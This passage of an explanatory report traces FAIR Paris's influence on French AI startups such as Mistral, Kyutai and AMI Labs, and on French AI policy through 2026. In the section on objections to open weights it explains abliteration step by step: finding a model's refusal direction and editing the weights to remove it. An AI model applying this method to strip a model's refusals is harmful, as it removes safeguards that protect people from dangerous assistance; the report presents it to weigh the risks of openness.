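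Asterès counts three former members of FAIR Paris among Kyutai's six founders. Edouard Grave had worked on LLaMA, Hervé Jégou on FAISS and DINO, and Alexandre Défossez on audio. Three may be an undercount, because a fourth founder, Neil Zeghidour, wrote his doctoral thesis at FAIR and the École Normale Supérieure before moving to Google. Grave had left Meta nine months before Kyutai was announced, so the group did not leave together to start it.

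Kyutai's best-known release is Moshi, a voice assistant that can listen and talk at the same time. It uses methods these researchers brought with them. Older assistants convert speech into text, have a language model write a reply and then read it aloud, which adds delay and loses the tone of voice. Moshi instead uses a codec, a network that compresses sound into a short sequence of tokens, so that a language model can predict speech much as it predicts text. The model handles the user's voice and its own as two parallel streams and can reply in about a fifth of a second.

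Moshi's codec built on EnCodec, which Défossez had led work on at FAIR, and SoundStream, which Zeghidour had led work on at Google. Kyutai published a detailed paper on Moshi in 2024 and released the weights under a licence that allows commercial use, which Meta's licence for the first LLaMA did not.

Nabla has a looser link to FAIR. According to Asterès, a former research engineering manager from FAIR Paris co-founded the company in 2018 to reduce doctors' administrative work with AI. Nabla sells a product to clinics and is not a research lab, and there is little sign that the product grew out of FAIR's research.

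Asterès also mentions WaveForms AI, a voice company in Silicon Valley. One of its two founders was a doctoral student at FAIR Paris and then worked at OpenAI. That founder returned to Meta when it bought the company in August 2025.

### The cuts of 2025 and LeCun's exit

In the spring of 2025, Joëlle Pineau announced that she would step down after eight years running FAIR, and Robert Fergus, one of the lab's founders, came back from Google DeepMind to replace her. In June, Meta invested 14.3 billion dollars in the data-labelling company Scale AI and put its 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Fortune (2025) reported that after the reorganisation LeCun, who had founded FAIR, answered to Wang.

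On 22 October 2025 Meta told staff it was cutting about 600 jobs in this division. Wang argued in a memo that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision", according to Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025). The cuts affected FAIR and the teams for AI products and infrastructure, but spared TBD Lab, a new group with many of Meta's most expensive recruits. Most of the losses were at FAIR, according to a New York Times report cited in SlashGear's *Meta Is Slashing Hundreds Of AI Jobs*. It is unclear how many were in Paris.

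Euronews reported in *Meta to cut 600 jobs from its artificial intelligence division* (2025) that Meta kept hiring for its superintelligence work while making these cuts. The cuts were therefore more a shift from long-term research to the next large model than a retreat from AI.

LeCun announced his departure the following month. One reason was frustration at not getting enough resources, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in parlonsfutur's *Départ de Yann LeCun, frustrations de la nouvelle équipe*. He also disagreed with Meta's heavy bet on language models, which he has long argued will not reach human-level intelligence on their own.

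### AMI Labs

LeCun's new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, is based in Paris and is developing what he calls world models, systems that understand the physical world and have a lasting memory. Less than a month after announcing his exit, LeCun was discussing a deal with investors that would value the company at about 3.5 billion dollars before its launch, according to Smith (2025). AMI raised 1.03 billion dollars in March 2026.

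The chief executive of AMI Labs is Alexandre LeBrun, a co-founder of Nabla who had also worked at FAIR. AMI therefore drew on the lab directly through LeCun and indirectly through Nabla, which one of the lab's former managers had started.

AMI also inherited a research programme from FAIR, where LeCun and colleagues had developed the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A model that predicts the missing pixels of a video wastes capacity on unpredictable details, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. A JEPA model turns the visible and hidden parts of the video into lists of numbers that summarise their content, and learns to predict the hidden part's summary from the visible part's. These summaries can omit the unpredictable details. As with DINO, the designers have to stop the network from producing the same summary for every input.

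Adrien Bardes, whose doctorate in Paris was supervised jointly by LeCun and Jean Ponce, was the first author of a 2024 paper that applied JEPA to video, and both supervisors were co-authors. His doctorate therefore contributed fairly directly to the ideas behind AMI. But FAIR had also developed JEPA in North America, and Meta keeps the models it trained there.

AMI's founders have said they will keep publishing. It is too early to judge whether they will do so once they have a product to protect, or whether world models will justify the investment. For now, AMI is better evidence of LeCun's standing with investors than of technical success.

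### The 2026 departure plan and the lab's size

In November 2026, La Lettre reported in *Meta France lance un plan de départs* that Meta was finalising a plan for about 100 of its 300 employees in France to leave. Ficca (2026), in *Meta supprime un tiers de ses effectifs en France*, described 100 as the upper limit. The departures are voluntary and follow a French procedure called a *rupture conventionnelle collective*, in which an employer negotiates terms with staff representatives and the labour authorities must approve the agreement.

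According to *Meta also invites employees to resign* (Williams, 2026), people who leave would receive 2.15 months' salary for each year of service, plus up to ten months of leave at 80% of gross pay while they look for other work. A researcher with eight years at Meta would get a little over 17 months' salary, which would be useful to anyone thinking of starting a company.

It is unclear whether the plan covers FAIR Paris. Williams describes the terms in some detail but does not mention the lab. When Meta announced in January 2024 that it would cut 94 of its 358 French jobs, Eurofound (2024), the European Union's agency for working conditions, recorded that the plan would not affect the AI research teams in Paris. This precedent is only weak evidence that the lab is exempt in 2026, because Meta has since made deep cuts at FAIR itself.

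The lab's present size is also unknown. The estimate of about 62 researchers in France, which may include people on other Meta teams, dates from spring 2025, before the October cuts and LeCun's exit. If 60 researchers were still at Meta and the plan excluded them, more than two in five of the other 240 employees would have to leave to reach 100 departures. Meta was still hiring for the lab in June 2026.

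### Other explanations for the startups

In a study that Meta paid for, Asterès says that FAIR Paris "has likely contributed" to the careers of the founders of Mistral, Kyutai and AMI Labs. It also says that nobody can establish a causal link between time at the lab and the success of these ventures.

French education is one rival explanation. Mistral's three founders met at university, according to Contrary Research, whereas Asterès says that part of the founding team met at FAIR. Both can be true, since a founding team includes early employees. Lample and Mensch studied at the École Polytechnique and Lacroix at the École Normale Supérieure, which both select students through demanding mathematics exams. Mensch then wrote his doctoral thesis at Inria. One of his supervisors was Julien Mairal, who later supervised Caron.

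ChatGPT's release in November 2022 helps explain why Mistral appeared in 2023, because it made investors eager to fund anyone who could build a large language model. The schools' teaching doesn't explain the timing, since they had trained strong mathematicians for two centuries without producing a company like Mistral. The lab doesn't fully explain it either, since it had already existed for eight years.

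Google is also part of the explanation, having supplied one of Mistral's three founders and some of the expertise behind Moshi. Six of the leavers in the Asterès study had in turn joined Google DeepMind in Paris. With two large American labs in the city, researchers could change employers without moving, and startups could recruit from both. This makes it difficult to separate FAIR's effect from that of having both labs there.

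Money and connections also helped Mistral. *Mistral's secret powerbroker keeps Europe's AI hopes alive* (Berthelot and Bergen, 2025) reports that Jean-Charles Samuelian-Werve, a French entrepreneur, was the company's co-founding adviser and sits on its board. Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D to push sovereign AI* (2026) shows that its backers include the American firms Andreessen Horowitz and Lightspeed and the French state investment bank Bpifrance. Its customers include the French defence ministry and the public employment agency. Public contracts help explain how Mistral grew, but not how it produced a good model within months of its founding.

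That speed is the best evidence of the lab's influence. In early 2023, few people had trained a large language model on thousands of chips, and Lample, Lacroix, Lachaux and Thibaut Lavril had just done so at Meta's expense. The investors who put 105 million euros into a company without a product were presumably paying mostly for that experience.

FAIR was not Mistral's only source of researchers. Teven Le Scao, Lucile Saulnier and Thomas Wang, who also co-wrote the Mistral 7B paper, had worked on BLOOM, the open language model that an international group of researchers trained in 2022 on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. Without FAIR Paris, a French company could still have hired people who knew how to train a large model, but it would have had far fewer to choose from.

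## The lab's influence on French AI policy and summit positions

Researchers at FAIR Paris built models and founded companies, but other people made the case for open AI to the French government. They included LeCun, who worked in New York, and Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, who had come from Google DeepMind. Meta lobbied as a company. The lab's influence on policy is therefore harder to trace than its influence on Mistral, even where the positions in official documents were close to FAIR's own practice.

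### The Villani report of 2018

In 2017 Prime Minister Édouard Philippe asked Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, to prepare a national AI strategy. Villani's team came from Inria, the French Digital Council and the defence procurement agency, and included nobody from Facebook. But in *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence*, Villani (2018) credits Yann Ollivier, a former research associate, with helping to set the initial guidelines. Ollivier moved from the CNRS to FAIR Paris at about that time. This is the closest link between the lab and the report, though Villani doesn't say what Ollivier advised.

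Much of the report was unwelcome to a company like Facebook. Villani wrote that France and Europe were in many respects "cybercolonies" and complained that a few very large companies kept most of the benefits of data. The report suggested that the state could force companies to open some data of public interest. It also lamented that private and often foreign companies were recruiting researchers from state laboratories every week.

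Villani's proposals on research careers suited the lab better. One was to make it easier for public researchers to divide their time between a laboratory and a company, much as LeCun did between New York University and Facebook. When President Macron presented the strategy on 29 March 2018, he promised to let researchers spend half their time with a company, up from a fifth, and a 2019 law made the change. It also helped Google and every other company that wanted to share staff with French laboratories. LeCun had a public exchange with Frédérique Vidal, the research minister, on the day of Macron's speech, but this was too late to shape the report because Villani's mission had ended three weeks earlier.

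### The AI Commission of 2024

The government set up an Artificial Intelligence Commission in September 2023, chaired by the economist Philippe Aghion and the technology executive Anne Bouverot. LeCun and Mensch were among its 15 members, according to the French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024). Cédric O, the former secretary of state for digital affairs, was also a member, and by then he advised Mistral and held shares in it. Members served in a personal capacity, so LeCun and Mensch did not formally represent their companies, Meta and Mistral. None of the members worked at FAIR Paris.

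The commission firmly favoured openness, concluding that open foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) pose no significant additional risk compared with closed ones. It accepted that open models cut the cost of producing disinformation by 70% and make it easier to create sexual images of people without their consent. But it argued that restricting new models would not reduce the danger, because models already in circulation could do both. It cited a study by RAND, an American research organisation, as evidence that models gave no more help with biological weapons than a search engine.

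The commission treated openness as a matter of degree. To reuse a model, people need its code, its weights and a permissive licence. To inspect or modify it properly, they also need the right tools and some knowledge of the training methods and data. By this standard, Meta and Mistral were only partly open. The commission noted that Meta's licence for Llama 2 excluded services with more than 700 million users.

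The commission's fourth recommendation was a strategy to support open AI systems internationally, along with outside organisations able to inspect and evaluate them. The commission wanted to protect individual contributors from liability for what a company does with their model, and to spend public money on work that companies would neglect, such as adapting models to rare languages. The whole plan would cost 27 billion euros over five years, but the commission budgeted nothing for this recommendation.

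These positions were close to what LeCun and Mensch were saying in public. The commission met in 23 plenary sessions and described its report as a majority consensus, without recording who had proposed what. LeCun and Mensch may have persuaded the other members, or the government may have picked people who already agreed with them.

Critics published a counter-report accusing the commission of neglecting the risks of AI. The commission had written that today's AI would not lead to the end of humanity, and that such hypothetical prospects could not be the "alpha and omega" of policy. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed the best-known warning on the subject, a statement by the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The commission described this statement, but its footnote mistakenly cites an earlier letter that had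 asked for a six-month pause in training.

The charge of neglect is only partly fair. The commission listed accidents and dangerous emergent behaviour among the risks, and asked France to develop the means to evaluate the most advanced systems. But it opposed putting a single French "AI Safety Office" in charge of all enforcement, preferring to divide the work among each sector's authorities. In January 2025 the government created INESIA, a national institute for AI evaluation and security that coordinates existing public bodies.

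### France and the EU AI Act

While the commission was at work, France was trying to soften the EU's AI Act, which began as product-safety legislation with stricter rules for riskier uses. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for developers of foundation models, regardless of how customers used the models. Cédric O helped organise an open letter against the draft, and more than 150 executives signed it, including LeCun.

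That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules for these models. Developers would have published model cards, standard descriptions of a model's abilities and limits, and faced no penalties at first. Mensch argued publicly that the law should cover products, not the underlying models. He compared a model to a programming language, which nobody regulates because criminals can write malware in it. Macron warned in December that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced.

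Negotiators reached a deal that month, and France dropped its resistance in February 2024. The final law contains binding rules for general-purpose models but exempts some open models from certain requirements. A developer who publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence need not prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

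The exemption does not apply to models that pose a systemic risk, which the law presumes of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. At six operations per parameter for each training token, the largest version of the first LLaMA falls well short:

- Training LLaMA-65B: 6 × 65 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.5 × 10²³ operations, about an eighteenth of the threshold

Mistral gained more from the exemption than Meta did. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence that limits the number of users does not count as open, which rules out Llama's. Mistral's Apache 2.0 models qualify. In July 2025, Mistral signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which Meta refused to sign.

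Mistral probably influenced the French position. The rules would have applied directly to the company, it had a former minister among its advisers, and ministers used arguments much like its own. But Germany, which had its own model developer in Aleph Alpha, took the same position, as did Italy. French ministers might also have defended a promising national company without prompting. FAIR Paris is not known to have been involved.

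Mistral's case for openness looked more opportunistic after February 2024, when it launched its strongest model without publishing the weights and announced a partnership with Microsoft. Some members of the European Parliament objected that the company had presented itself as Europe's independent alternative during the negotiations.

### The Paris AI Action Summit

Macron and Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi co-chaired the summit on 10 and 11 February 2025 (Desmarais, 2025, *Here's what has been announced at the AI Action Summit*). Bouverot, who had co-chaired the commission, was Macron's special envoy for the event.

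About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a declaration calling for AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". Calling for "open" AI does not commit the signatories to publishing model weights. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The US government gave no detailed reason, but Vice-President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation in a speech at the summit.

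Two projects launched at the summit did more for openness than the declaration. Current AI, a foundation for AI in the public interest, started with $400 million from governments, charities and companies including Google. ROOST develops free tools that help online platforms detect harmful material, such as images of child abuse. Martin Tisné, who led the creation of Current AI, had sat on the commission with LeCun and Mensch. He is the clearest personal link between the commission's recommendation on openness and the summit, but he came from philanthropy, not Meta.

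Macron also used the summit to promote French business. He announced 109 billion euros of investment, much of it for data centres, and urged television viewers to download Mistral's assistant, Le Chat, instead of ChatGPT. Mistral was one of 60 European companies that formed an alliance at the summit and asked for a "drastically simplified" regulatory framework, according to Agence Europe's *60 major companies join forces to help European AI take off*.

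### LeCun's case for openness and the objections

LeCun expects people to get most of their information through AI assistants. If a few companies in California or China controlled them all, those companies would have great power over what everyone else reads and believes. He therefore wants many assistants that reflect different languages and values, for the same reason that a democracy needs more than one newspaper. Few organisations can afford to train a large model from scratch, so this variety depends on someone publishing a model that others can adapt. He adds that open software such as Linux became secure because so many people could inspect and repair it.

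The argument also assumes the systems are not dangerous enough to justify keeping them closed. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun was still calling large language models a dead end in July 2026. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by October he had "zero concerns" about human extinction.

Safety researchers such as Yoshua Bengio worry more about future models than about the first LLaMA. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can undo that training. One cheap method is abliteration. Andy Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that the tendency to refuse depends largely on a single direction in a model's internal activity, which they found in three steps:

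1. Run a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones through the model.
2. Average the model's internal activity for each set, and subtract one average from the other.
3. Scale the result to length 1 to obtain the refusal direction, *r*.

They could then edit each matrix of weights, *W*, that writes to this internal activity:

*W′* = *W* − *r rᵀW*

The edited model can no longer write anything along *r*, so it mostly stops refusing, while its other abilities barely change. The procedure needs no further training.

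The French commission correctly pointed out that people can get round the safeguards of closed models too. But, as with LLaMA, nobody can recall or repair a downloaded copy of an open model. The comparison with Linux fails here because people install security updates for the protection, while someone who has deliberately removed a model's safeguards has no reason to put them back.

LeCun's argument about concentration of power is stronger, since closed weights do leave control with a few companies. The case for open weights therefore depends largely on how much additional harm a freely available model could enable. The commission's reassuring evidence came from models available by early 2024, which is a poor basis for judging those of late 2026.

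### The Paris Call and the European lab

The next summit took place in India in February 2026. The EU endorsed the leaders' declaration, according to the European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders’ Declaration* (2026), but the EU's endorsement is weak evidence of France's own view of open models.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is more informative. Macron obtained it on 9 November 2026 at a meeting of about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of whom joined by video. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries, ten companies and four civil-society groups. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one company, Sakana AI. Both list Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reported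 in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that Meta, Google, the United States and China did not sign.

Developers who signed promised to disclose known risks and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate". They also promised mechanisms to shut down model operations "within their control", which in practice excludes weights that others have downloaded. They acknowledged the risk that people could remove safeguards from open-weight models, naming abliteration as the example, and the importance of preserving the benefits of openness for research, innovation and safety. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the agreement was weak. That criticism is fair, since the signatories set no common limits on risk.

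Even so, France had shifted since 2024, when its commission saw no significant extra risk in open models. LeCun had not changed his mind and Meta stayed out, which counts against the idea that either was steering French policy by late 2026. Mistral evidently found the text acceptable.

On 2 December 2026, France and six other countries launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris with the European Commission. It will create a non-profit lab for open research with initial funding of more than 1 billion euros, according to Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). Private partners, including the chipmaker AMD and the German technology company Schwarz Digits, have pledged 800 million euros over five years. The participating countries also plan to provide 100 million GPU-hours a year on public computers, equal to about 11,400 chips running all year and enough to train LLaMA-65B nearly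 100 times a year even on 2023 chips. The lab should open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

The new lab resembles FAIR in its early years. Its founders want to do research that is too long-term for venture capital and needs too much computing power for universities. They also want to look beyond large language models. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written news summary, mentions models of the physical world, which LeCun also works on at AMI Labs.

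This resemblance is only weak evidence of LeCun's influence. Researchers elsewhere also work on such models, and a new public lab has good reason to avoid competing directly with the largest companies. A European lab also had other backers. France, Germany and the European Commission had planned a non-profit frontier AI initiative for early 2026, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative*, and the December project may have grown out of it.

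### Other explanations for the French position

French policy has consistently sought technological independence. Villani warned about cybercolonies five years before LLaMA and Mistral appeared. In December 2026 Macron urged Europe to invest faster to keep up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Emmanuel Macron appelle l’Europe à accélérer ses investissements dans l’IA* (2026). Open weights serve this aim at low cost, because a French ministry can run an American model on its own servers. But independence doesn't require openness, since a government could also support a national company that keeps its models closed. Macron kept promoting Mistral after it began to do so.

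France's older policy on software and data better explains its preference for openness. The government opened a public data portal in 2011, and in 2012 the prime minister told ministries to consider free software when choosing their tools, both before FAIR Paris existed. A 2016 law then made much public data open by default. France had also provided public computing power for BLOOM months before Meta released LLaMA. Officials used to these policies would have needed little persuasion from LeCun.

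Mistral's commercial interest best explains the timing and content of France's stand on the AI Act. The company was seven months old when the three governments proposed their codes of conduct, and binding rules on models would have raised its costs. Its interest explains less about French policy in 2018, before Mistral existed, or about the Paris Call, which placed new expectations on the company. FAIR Paris is indirectly connected to Mistral's lobbying through two of the company's founders, Lample and Lacroix.
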